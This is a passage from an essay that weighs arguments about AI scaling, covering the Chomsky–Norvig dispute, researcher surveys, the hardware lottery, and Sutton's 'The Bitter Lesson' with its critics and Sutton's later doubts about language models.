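Marcus's forecast is harder to test. He still expects progress to come from hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounts to general intelligence. He would have a strong case if larger models kept making elementary mistakes and a hybrid avoided them with far less computing. The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason to expect such mistakes to persist. In his model of uneven AI performance, which the Econlib essay describes, scaling improves the average answer but leaves errors that users cannot easily foresee.

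The second half is hard to judge because the two approaches have begun to merge. Chatbots now write and run code, and some write proofs for a program like Lean to check. Marcus could reasonably call these systems hybrids. Supporters of scaling could reply that the models learned to use such tools through training, without anyone writing rules for when to use them. A fair test would require both sides to agree in advance on what counts as a hybrid.

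## Why researchers object

Some objections to scaling don't depend on forecasts. A researcher can expect larger models to keep improving and still think that they explain little, that too few people can study them, or that they crowd out better ideas. Researchers also have personal motives for objecting, such as wanting the skills they spent years acquiring to stay valuable. Sutton attributes part of the resistance to scaling to such motives, but a critic who has them may still be right, because the strength of an objection depends on the evidence for it.

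### Chomsky and Norvig on insight

At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about statistical models of language. Chomsky answered that they had some successes and many failures. He added that their builders defined success only as "approximating unanalyzed data", a notion he thought was new in the history of science.

Peter Norvig of Google spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to statistics. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he replies that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right about the world. He also went through recent articles in Science and Cell and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged all of them to be more about accurate description than insight. His survey is weak evidence,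 since he did the judging himself and admits he may be biased.

Norvig does better against Chomsky's technical arguments. In 1957 Chomsky compared "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He wrote that no English speaker had met either sentence or any of its parts, yet only the first is grammatical. He took this to show that a model based on frequency could not tell them apart. In 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it gave the first sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, using books printed before 1955 so that Chomsky's sentence could not affect the result. His model made the first sentence about 10,000 times more probable.

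Norvig also concedes Chomsky's point that a model that looks back a fixed number of words can't always make a verb agree with its subject. In "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "I" however many times the speaker repeats "ever", and enough repetitions will put "I" outside the words the model looks at. Norvig replies that this rules out only one kind of statistical model.

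The word "insight" is harder to define. Norvig imagines three theories of how many handshakes take place when all the justices of the US Supreme Court greet one another. One is the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which works because each of *n* justices shakes *n* − 1 hands, and multiplying those numbers counts every handshake twice. Another adds up, for each justice, the number of more junior colleagues. The last is a table that lists the answer for every number of justices from 0 to 9. All three give 36 for the present court of nine, but if Congress adds a tenth justice, the table has no entry, while the formula gives 45.

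Large models often have insight if the word means covering new cases, as the formula does. A language model answers questions that are not in its training text, which no table could do. The objection is much stronger if insight means an explanation that a person can understand and reason with. Norvig agrees that nobody can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them. Chomsky wants something narrower, an account of the principles behind human language, and a program can write good English without providing one.

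A readable explanation can also be wrong, as Norvig shows with the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of text, he found that "I before E" alone is right 79 percent of the time. Adding the exception lowers this to 75 percent, because words like "science" and "society" outnumber words like "receive". In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman similarly complained that most statisticians assumed a simple model of nature and then drew conclusions about the model rather than about nature.

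A method that works still needs explaining. Its high score becomes part of an explanation when researchers change one ingredient at a time and see which ones matter, as the Minerva researchers did with model size, training text and voting. Norvig similarly suggests that people can learn from where a model succeeds and fails and how it improves with more data. On this view, McCarthy's complaint applies to unexplained results, however much computing they took.

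### Who can study the models

Controlled comparisons require access to the models, which many researchers lack. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. About 69 percent of the interviewees worked in universities and the rest in industry, and most were in North America. All had published at least three papers in the field, so the sample leaves out beginners and people who left the field early.

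Most of them doubted that experiments on models they could not inspect were good science. One who worked on language models in industry defended such experiments by making the same comparison to the Large Hadron Collider as Beltagy. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider and the Hubble telescope are public projects, unlike most large language models. A company can also withdraw a model. When OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers, outside researchers who had relied on it could no longer repeat their experiments.

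The interviewees thought shared software had generally made research easier to reproduce, "except for those tech companies who share nothing", as one put it. But open research can still be careless. One interviewee recalled discovering an hour before a deadline that the students on a paper had used two different programs to split text into tokens. They submitted it anyway, reasoning that fixing the mistake could only improve the results.

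Unequal access to computing power is a separate problem. One interviewee remembered when everyone knew that Google's system was better because it drew on the entire internet, and nobody expected academics to match it, but said that reviewers now do. Another worried about "an upper class of AI" whose models everyone else must build on but cannot recreate. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, says universities are not developing the leading models because of the models' scale and cost. Even using a model can be expensive, as Epoch found with the Erdős problems.

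Researchers at large technology companies told Gururaja and colleagues that they too were short of computing power, so feeling short of it is poor evidence of a gap between universities and companies. Better evidence is that academics cannot train a comparable model to check a company's claims. This is a good reason to object to how companies research scaling, but a weaker objection to scaling itself, because a company could publish everything about a large model, and a small model kept secret would be just as hard to study.

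### The hardware lottery

Even in a fair comparison on today's computers, a method may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery" in a paper of the same name.

Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each parameter, dates from 1963 by her account, and researchers reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had most of the components of modern image recognition. But most researchers did not consider deep networks, which have many layers, promising until decades later.

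Hooker attributes the late success of neural networks to processors that were poorly suited to them. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and lost time fetching numbers from memory. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for games and films, could do many multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

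Today the same chips may be holding other ideas back. Capsule networks were an attempt to fix some weaknesses of standard image networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Hooker reports that they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that most AI researchers use. Designing a new chip takes two or three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so few people will do it for an unproven idea.

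This weakens the argument that a method must be the best because it won. But it doesn't show that any particular losing method was better, and Hooker admits that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware. The transformer is a partial example, since it suits graphics chips but also makes better use of long passages than older networks.

Her history of neural networks also supports Moravec. The researchers had a good idea in the 1980s but lacked machines that could run it, and he said AI in general had the same problem. A method can fail for lack of computing, but more computing helps some methods far more than others.

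### Status, reviewers and careers

Researchers tend to look down on easy work. According to the interviewees, NLP researchers rush to apply a new method to one task after another. When the easy gains run out, they look for the method's flaws and for new directions. Most interviewees saw the early work as low-status, even though it gets many citations. They described it with phrases like "low difficulty" and "obvious idea".

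Researchers disagreed about whether scaling was low-status work. Some thought it was, and one said that once you have the graphics chip, "it's like, super simple". A minority gave scaling higher status, saying that other people underestimated the engineering and that larger models did things nobody had expected. Contempt for scaling therefore rests partly on the doubtful claim that it is easy. Several companies trained models on too little data for their size until the Chinchilla paper, and Meta never managed to release its Behemoth model.

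Peer review rewards novelty inconsistently. One interviewee said that a researcher who adapts BERT to yet another task will probably get high accuracy, "And that's fine. That's the end." Reviewers no longer find such results surprising enough to publish. But interviewees complained that beating the best score on a benchmark (a standard test) was the only kind of result that needed no further justification. One said that anyone who tries to break with the dominant approach gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". If they are right, reviewers favor small improvements to familiar methods over radical alternatives to scaling.

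Years of experience building language programs by hand have also become less valuable, though beginners have benefited. Some interviewees had seen the time new students need to get started fall from six months to a few weeks, and some taught people with no computer science background to build such programs by writing instructions for a model. One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics who left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.

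Experiences like these give people a motive to object, but nobody has shown how often people object because of them. The departures also provide a reason to object, because if nearly everyone works on one approach and it reaches a limit, few people will know enough about the alternatives to replace it. In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the main NLP archive cited BERT. Neural networks were out of favor until about 2011, and the field was lucky that some researchers had kept working on them.

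### The AI effect

Enthusiasts often accuse critics of the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a computer can do it. The evidence for this habit is mostly remarks describing it, such as McCorduck's about the chorus of critics.

Hofstadter is the best single case, because his opinions about chess before and after Deep Blue are on record. But he could equally have been learning from an experiment. He admitted he had been wrong, which people who quietly move the standard do not do. To measure the effect, someone would have to ask a large group what a task requires, wait until a program can do it, and ask the same people again.

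AI researchers themselves caused some of the relabeling of successful programs. According to AAAI, after several periods of overpromising, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and preferred to present their work as statistics.

In the interviews, several NLP researchers spoke of "solved" problems. When asked what this meant, most said that a dataset could be solved but a problem rarely or never could. Many wanted performance equal to a person's and thought existing tests could not establish it. This may be true, but no program could refute the claim that a problem can never be solved.

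### The surveys

Two surveys asked researchers directly about scaling. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports on one that ran in May and June 2022, shortly before the release of Minerva and ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
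|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |

The largest gap in the survey was in the first row, where researchers overestimated support for scaling among their colleagues by 30 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models had not reflected what most people in the field believed.

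The sample was small and uneven. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Of the 327, 73 percent were academics and 58 percent were in the United States, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter. Still, for the average guess to be right about the whole field, nonrespondents would have to agree nearly three times as often as respondents did.

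The statement in the first row was also extreme. It said that established techniques, given the computing and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve every important real-world problem, so someone who expected scaling to solve nine problems out of ten should have disagreed. In the same survey, 57 percent said recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence. The 17 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 83 percent expected a plateau.

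Two other survey answers are relevant to the AI effect. About 51 percent of respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, but only 36 percent thought tests made of text could measure this. Most respondents had therefore rejected such tests as proof of understanding before ChatGPT passed so many of them, so critics among that majority had not changed their standard in response.

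In the other survey, which accompanied the AAAI report, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, while the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models. The original wording is broader than either, and it leaves open whether a new training method that needs a lot of computing, such as the one behind o3, counts as scaling a current approach.

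The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent were mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55 percent chose reasoning, while 31 percent chose robots and other AI systems with bodies. If the questions on general intelligence attracted similar shares, the 76 percent figure is based on about 150 to 260 people. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind Marcus recommends.

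Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the report, complained to New Scientist that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what they were building. His complaint is a version of the insight claim and could be true even if scaling succeeds.

### How good are the experts' forecasts?

How much weight a survey of experts deserves depends on how accurate their past forecasts have been. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks were also too low.

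The same experts are cautious about the long term. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To qualify, a system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

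Underestimating test scores is a reason to trust these dates less, but it does not prove that they are too late, because a program can do very well on tests and still be unable to do a job. For work outside the laboratory, enthusiasts have usually predicted success too early, as Mercer did with translation and Hinton with radiology.

### Interests on both sides

Companies that sell computing, or that have borrowed and spent heavily to buy it, benefit when people believe in scaling. IBM had this interest when it took up speech recognition, as did Altman when he denied that scaling had hit a wall. Norvig, while working at Google, defended statistical methods partly by noting that the successors of Shannon's theory earn trillions of dollars a year and those of Chomsky's earn well under a billion. He granted that this might seem crass. The revenue shows that the methods are useful, which Chomsky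 had not denied.

Opinions vary somewhat with employment. In the 2022 survey, 82 percent of academics but only 58 percent of people in industry thought private firms had too much influence on the field. People who thought so were also more likely to say that the field focused too much on scale. The correlation was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was the strongest that Michael and colleagues found between questions on different subjects. They suggest that some people distrust industry because they dislike expensive research. People could also dislike scaling because it gives power to companies.

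Hooker worked at Google, which designs chips for neural networks, when she warned that such chips make unusual ideas harder to pursue. Arguing against her employer's interests makes her more credible, but her argument still depends on what happened to backpropagation and capsule networks.

Knowing people's motives helps in deciding which claims to check most carefully, but it is no substitute for checking them. Jelinek's employer wanted to sell computers and Wilks feared for the theories he cared about, yet each was right about part of their dispute, and no one in 1993 could have worked out from their motives which of them to believe.

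## Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as a reply

Defenders of scaling often answer the brute-force objection by citing "The Bitter Lesson", a two-page essay that Rich Sutton posted on his website on March 13, 2019. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay had become "a bit of biblical text" for people who build the leading language models. To decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, they ask whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it would benefit automatically from more computing power.

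### The argument in four steps

Sutton draws the lesson from a pattern he sees in 70 years of AI research:

1. The cost of computing falls exponentially, so researchers will eventually have far more of it than they have now.
2. Most researchers work as though the amount were fixed. A typical project ends before cheaper computing makes much difference, which leaves built-in knowledge as one of the few ways to improve results.
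3. Built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Later the gains level off, and the knowledge may even hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from researchers who take the opposite approach and scale up search and learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can use almost any amount of computing.

Suppose a program with hand-written knowledge does as well as a general program that needs 100 times as much computing. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, then in about 13 years the general program will cost no more to run than the hand-written one does today. Writing the knowledge in by hand therefore probably makes sense for a doctoral student with four years to finish, but not for a laboratory planning for the next 20 years.

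But falling prices alone don't make the general program win, because the hand-written one runs on the same cheaper computers. If both benefit equally, the hand-written program keeps its hundredfold advantage. Sutton's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that the gains from built-in knowledge level off. He says this happens because time researchers spend on knowledge is time they don't spend on scaling, and because knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale. He concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other" and says only that they tend to in practice. Critics can dispute this by finding cases where knowledge and computing worked well together.

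Sutton also has an argument that doesn't depend on the price of computation. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects, other agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods that let a program discover such things itself. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections without any concept of a patient, is an example of what he thinks goes wrong when people write the contents in by hand.

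### Why he thinks researchers resist

Sutton explains the resistance largely in psychological terms. He says people find it "personally satisfying" to build in what they know, and they become committed to the approach they have invested in. They then find it bitter when a method that ignores their ideas succeeds. Nielsen similarly says that people confuse problems they would enjoy understanding and programming with problems best solved that way.

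Researchers sometimes have a practical reason, rather than a psychological one, to build human knowledge into their systems. Sutton himself says that doing so gives better results within the length of a normal project, which matters to a researcher with a deadline. In a 2025 interview, he described people getting "locked into" human knowledge but added that he was speculating about why.

People can also accept the lesson too readily because it is humbling. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), the technology writer Drew Breunig says he found Sutton's essay easy to believe because it seemed to belong with the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, which had also made people less central to the universe. He became skeptical only when another writer applied the lesson to how companies organize their work. A conclusion is not more likely to be true because it is humbling, so the argument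 still has to rest on the historical record.

### What it answers

Sutton argues that critics have the plateau claim backward, because the gains from built-in knowledge are what level off. He answers the generality claim by describing search and learning as the most general methods, with examples from four fields. But he doesn't claim that a program built for one field would work in another, and Deep Blue would not have worked outside chess.

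Sutton hardly discusses the cost claim. He expects computing to get cheaper but doesn't ask who can afford it in the meantime or whether a particular result is worth the energy.

Sutton also doesn't refute the insight claim, which is that the winning programs taught people little about intelligence. He thinks critics wanted the wrong kind of insight. In his view, researchers should study how a system makes discoveries, and building in what people have already discovered makes this process harder to see. This is a reasonable research program, but it doesn't make Deep Blue's search any more informative about the mind.

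Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, argues that the two camps wanted different things. Bailey says researchers chose chess as a test of machine intelligence because they assumed a program could master it only by playing as people do. Deep Blue won in another way, so it passed the test without reaching the goal behind it. Bailey compares this to a Facebook experiment in which researchers wanted programs to learn English by bargaining with each other. The programs learned to bargain, but not in proper English. Speech recognition and computer vision have no such gap between the test and the goal, because people only want the program to recognize the words or the objects. Sutton's reply is therefore much stronger for someone who wants a working speech recognizer than for someone who wants to understand how people recognize speech.

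### Computer vision

Sutton's fourth example is computer vision. Early programs searched pictures for edges or described objects as "generalized cylinders", tubes that can bend and change in width. Later ones used SIFT, a hand-designed procedure that finds distinctive points in a picture and computes descriptions of them that change little when the object turns or appears at a different size. Sutton writes that researchers have since discarded all of this in favor of neural networks that "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

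The turning point came in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet object-recognition competition by a wide margin. Its makers trained it on two graphics chips and about 1.2 million hand-labeled pictures. AlexNet learned for itself which features to look for, which fits Sutton's argument. But it needed both the labeled pictures and the chips, so its win doesn't show how much of its success was due to computing power.

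AlexNet also had some built-in knowledge, because it was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in a picture. A detector for a 3-by-3-pixel pattern has nine parameters, and applying it across a 100-by-100-pixel grayscale picture takes about 90,000 multiplications. A layer that connected each of the 10,000 pixels to each of 10,000 outputs would need 100 million parameters and as many multiplications, and it would have to learn what an edge looks like separately for every part of the picture. Convolutional networks avoid this work because their designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere. This is one of the simple ways to think about space that Sutton says researchers should not build in.

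Later work supports Sutton better than his own example does. In 2020 Google researchers cut pictures into square patches and gave them to a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did slightly worse than similar convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge helped only while examples were scarce, as Sutton had described, though the general method needed hundreds of times as many pictures to catch up.

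Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins looked for broader evidence in *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024). They had language models read the titles and abstracts of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and judge how closely each paper followed Sutton's principles, such as preferring learning to hand engineering. They concluded that the field showed "a strong adherence" to them.

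This is good evidence that researchers moved in the direction Sutton described, but weak evidence of why. They may have followed fashion, tried to please reviewers or chosen methods that ran well on the available chips. Abstracts also show only what their writers wanted to emphasize. The language models' training data very likely included Sutton's essay and a lot of praise for it, which may have influenced their ratings. A better test of causes is to compare methods with more and less built-in knowledge at several scales, as Google's researchers did with their patches.

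### Where the human work goes

Six days after Sutton posted his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson* (2019). His main complaint is that people still have to supply the ingenuity, but now they do it by designing the network, choosing how to train it, and collecting and labeling the examples. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the color values from a camera change with the light, and the network had not learned to allow for this. Engineers could add a stage that corrects the colors, or they could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn the correction. Brooks regards both as building in knowledge, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to count only the first.

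Brooks is right that successful learning programs don't prove human ingenuity unnecessary, but Sutton never said it was. He wants researchers to apply their ingenuity to search and learning, where one improvement can help with many tasks, rather than to narrow rules, such as one about the color of stop signs. Brooks's argument is strongest against programs that learn from labeled data, since people have to produce new labels for each new task. It is weaker against language models, which learn mostly from unlabeled text, although people did write that text.

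Brooks also objects to the expense of learning everything from examples, which he thought would put AI research out of reach of individuals and even large university departments. He wrote that the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He concluded that researchers should consider the total cost of a solution, including the human work and the carbon emissions. Sutton's essay does not answer this objection.

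Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper. He wrote that, according to some computer designers, the doubling time for computation on a single chip was growing from one year to 20. If a dollar bought twice as much computing only every 20 years, the general program in the earlier example would need about 133 years instead of 13 to become as cheap as its rival is today. Nielsen, who described himself as a non-expert, expected a much more gradual slowdown. He guessed that specialized chips and three-dimensional circuits might still improve computing per dollar by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

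Companies have avoided the problem so far by spending more, and they can keep doing so for a while even if chips stop improving. But Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation and gives no reason to expect companies to keep increasing their budgets.

### Symmetries and other useful knowledge

Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who described a class of problems that are almost "hopeless" for ordinary deep learning but become solvable when researchers build in symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves the physics the same. One of Cranmer's examples is lattice field theory, in which physicists represent space and time as a grid of points. In some of these theories, one can make an independent choice at every point without changing anything an experiment could measure. With two choices at each of 100 points, there are about 10^30 combinations. A network with the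 symmetry built in treats them all as the same case, while one without it must learn from examples that they are equivalent. This is why Cranmer suspected that learning without the symmetry might take exponentially more data and computing.

Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed. He attributed rapid progress in several fields, including protein folding and computer graphics, to combining learning with expert knowledge. He thought the bitter lesson applied more to subjects "where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically".

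Sutton lists symmetries among the things that people should not build in, which directly conflicts with Cranmer and Rezende's position. They have the better case, because cheaper computing will not soon make up a factor of 10^30. Rezende's restriction also explains why Sutton's examples work. Physicists can write down their symmetries exactly, but nobody can do that for what makes a picture a picture of a cat.

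The forum post *The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong* makes a more general case for hybrids. Its example is quicksort, a common method that sorts a list by splitting it around one item and sorting the two parts the same way. On very short lists, this takes longer than inserting each item where it belongs, so programmers switch to the simpler method once the parts are small. The post argues that AI researchers drop such useful additions out of "misguided purity".

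But the quicksort addition does no harm when the list gets longer, and Sutton objects to knowledge that becomes a hindrance at larger scale. A commenter on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to "encode knowledge in a way that constrains incorrect solutions but not ...". Alpha-beta pruning does this, because it skips only moves that cannot change the program's choice, and chess programs still use it. The forward pruning in early chess programs sometimes discarded the best move, and a faster computer could not recover it. Exact knowledge can therefore stay useful at any scale, while rules of thumb are more likely to produce the plateau that Sutton describes.

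### Chosen examples and the long run

Sutton chose four fields that support his argument and did not look for counterexamples. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He also mentions factoring large numbers, where better algorithms have contributed far more than faster computers. Factoring a 100-digit number by trying every possible divisor could take 10^50 divisions, or about 3 × 10^27 years at 10^15 divisions a second. With modern algorithms, an ordinary computer can do it in hours. Nielsen argues that excluding such tasks from AI defines AI as whatever traditional programming does badly, which would make Sutton's lesson true almost by definition.

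Breunig also notes that in all four fields the goal is easy to measure and people can supply plenty of data. A program can check whether it has won a chess game, and a researcher can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. Many companies cannot define good work clearly enough for a program to learn from it, and employees soon learn to game whatever measure the company adopts. Sutton's lesson may still apply there, but his examples are not evidence that it does.

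Sutton also doesn't say when general methods will win, which is just as serious a problem. By his account, success in Go came 20 years after success in chess. A supporter can therefore dismiss any program that succeeds through built-in knowledge as a short-term winner. Breunig's examples show how hard it is to judge such cases. In August 2025 he praised a small program from the company Sapient, which had reported a score of about 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of several much larger language models. The program had only 27 million parameters and was trained specifically for those puzzles. Within about a year, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, had scored 98 percent, so Sutton's lesson held in this case.

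Breunig's other example is the chess program Stockfish. It beat Leela, a program modeled on AlphaZero, after its developers added a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's. A program designed only for chess thus overtook a more general one and stayed ahead. But Stockfish did this with search and learning, and its developers later removed their hand-written scoring formula. Whether Stockfish counts against Sutton depends on whether its specialized search methods count as knowledge of chess.

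### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people regard language models as the best proof of the lesson. Cook, in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, describes finding the essay through two articles that called GPT-4 "The Bitterer Lesson" and xAI's Grok 3 "Another Win" for it. Sutton is much less sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, he said, language models will be another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

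Sutton complains that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It has no goal beyond predicting text, so nothing makes one of its actions right and another wrong. It also stops learning once its makers release it, whereas an animal tries things, sees the results and adjusts for as long as it lives. Sutton thinks that if researchers understood how a squirrel learns, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

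This is a different standard from the one in the 2019 essay, where Sutton praised deep learning in speech recognition for "learning on huge training sets" of recordings that people had spoken and transcribed. By the 2019 standard, language models clearly follow his lesson. He has a reason to change the standard, because people have written only a limited amount of text. Epoch AI projects that AI companies will use up the public supply, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. But the change makes his lesson harder to test, because supporters of language models can credit computing if the models keep improving, and Sutton can blame human knowledge if something else replaces them.

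In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), Anna Rogers says she thinks language shows a limit to the lesson. Developers of language models stopped building their own knowledge of grammar into them, but they collected knowledge from everyone who had written the training text. Rogers notes that a program can produce as much information as it needs about a game by playing it, but it cannot produce facts about the world or new habits of speech in the same way. She concludes that a model of human knowledge will always depend on people.

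In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel defends language models as a starting point, arguing that imitation prepares a model to learn from experience. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A model that chose its words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would have nothing to learn from. A model that has learned from human text may be right often enough to improve. Patel compares such text to fossil fuels, which will run out but helped people reach the technology that can replace them. Andrew Trask makes the related argument in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that a program that learned everything from scratch would have to repeat much of the work that evolution and human culture have already done.

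When Patel raised this in the interview, Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up later, but in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". AlphaGo is a counterexample, because starting from human games didn't stop DeepMind from moving on to AlphaGo Zero. Language models trained further with reinforcement learning have also done very well at mathematics and programming. Sutton replies that mathematics consists of working out consequences, while knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience. That part of the dispute is still open.

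Karpathy accepts much of Sutton's description but doesn't agree that language models are a mistake. He calls them "ghosts" because they come from imitating human writing instead of from evolution. In remarks that Willison quotes, he says researchers can and should make them somewhat more like animals over time. If he is right, the two approaches may merge before it is clear which works better.

Sutton has since extended his objection to synthetic data, the text that developers generate with existing models when they run short of human writing. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix*, he thinks no simulation can capture other people's minds or the physical world. He also thinks someone has to decide what data to generate, so the method still depends on human judgment. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when they train repeatedly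 on their own output, but Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that this does not happen when developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so Sutton's objections matter less there.

His alternative is mostly a plan. In a lecture at MIT, which the student newspaper covered in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he described a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An OaK program would set itself problems, as a baby does with toys, and learn what its actions lead to. He admitted that he could not show it working on a large scale, because neural networks that keep learning tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to acquire new ones. He said researchers have needed a solution for 40 years.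 He said only that "we just have to see" whether something else will replace language models.

Sutton now has a commercial interest in the answer. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* calls Oak Lab. According to The Next Web, they aim to build, within five to ten years, a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Unlike the essay, this goal includes a deadline and numerical targets. Achieving it would also meet Brooks's complaint about power exactly.

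### What people cite it for

People cite "The Bitter Lesson" in support of three different claims: that general methods eventually beat hand-built ones, that more computing is enough to make AI progress, and that present methods will reach human-level AI. Sutton argues only for the first, which DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) summarizes accurately in saying that generic models have "tended to overtake more specialized domain-specific approaches, eventually".

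Sutton's own text contradicts the belief that scale is all you need, which Rogers calls the "hard" reading of the essay. He explains the success of speech recognition by saying that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so the success also depended on someone finding that means. Patel likewise reads the essay as advice to look for techniques that use computing effectively, rather than to use as much of it as possible. By this reading, companies that trained oversized models before Chinchilla were not following Sutton's advice, even though they used enormous amounts of computing.

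The hard reading can still influence what people work on. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), in which a large group of researchers presented a collection of tests for language models, warns against spending effort on problems that are "likely to be solved by scale alone". That is sensible if researchers can identify those problems, but Sutton's essay doesn't explain how. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's view that OpenAI staked its future on scaling and created a for-profit business to pay for it. Branwen thought this was reasonable even if the idea turned out to be wrong, because OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's methods.

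An Econlib essay, which its writer announced in *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026), treats Sutton's history lesson as a forecast. The writer says in the announcement that someone who reads Sutton years late can see how his predictions are doing. But Sutton wrote mainly about the past. The essay offers three pieces of evidence in his favor, and two of them, AlphaZero and the success of convolutional networks, came before he published in 2019. Only the third, language models, can test a prediction. The writer compares today's spending on AI to the Manhattan Project and says that if scaling leads to more intelligence, adding hardware should keep producing better AI. The writer also argues that scaling alone won't lead to superintelligence, because human insight still has to direct it.

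Forecasters who extend trends in AI need stronger assumptions than Sutton's. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence assumes that AI development will continue within the current paradigm. This is prudent for a safety plan, because developers need to be ready in case it does. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released the same year, uses effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms, to calculate how much work AI could automate. Sutton's history makes it plausible that more computing will help, but it does not show how much computing a given job will require, or whether today's methods can learn to do it at all.

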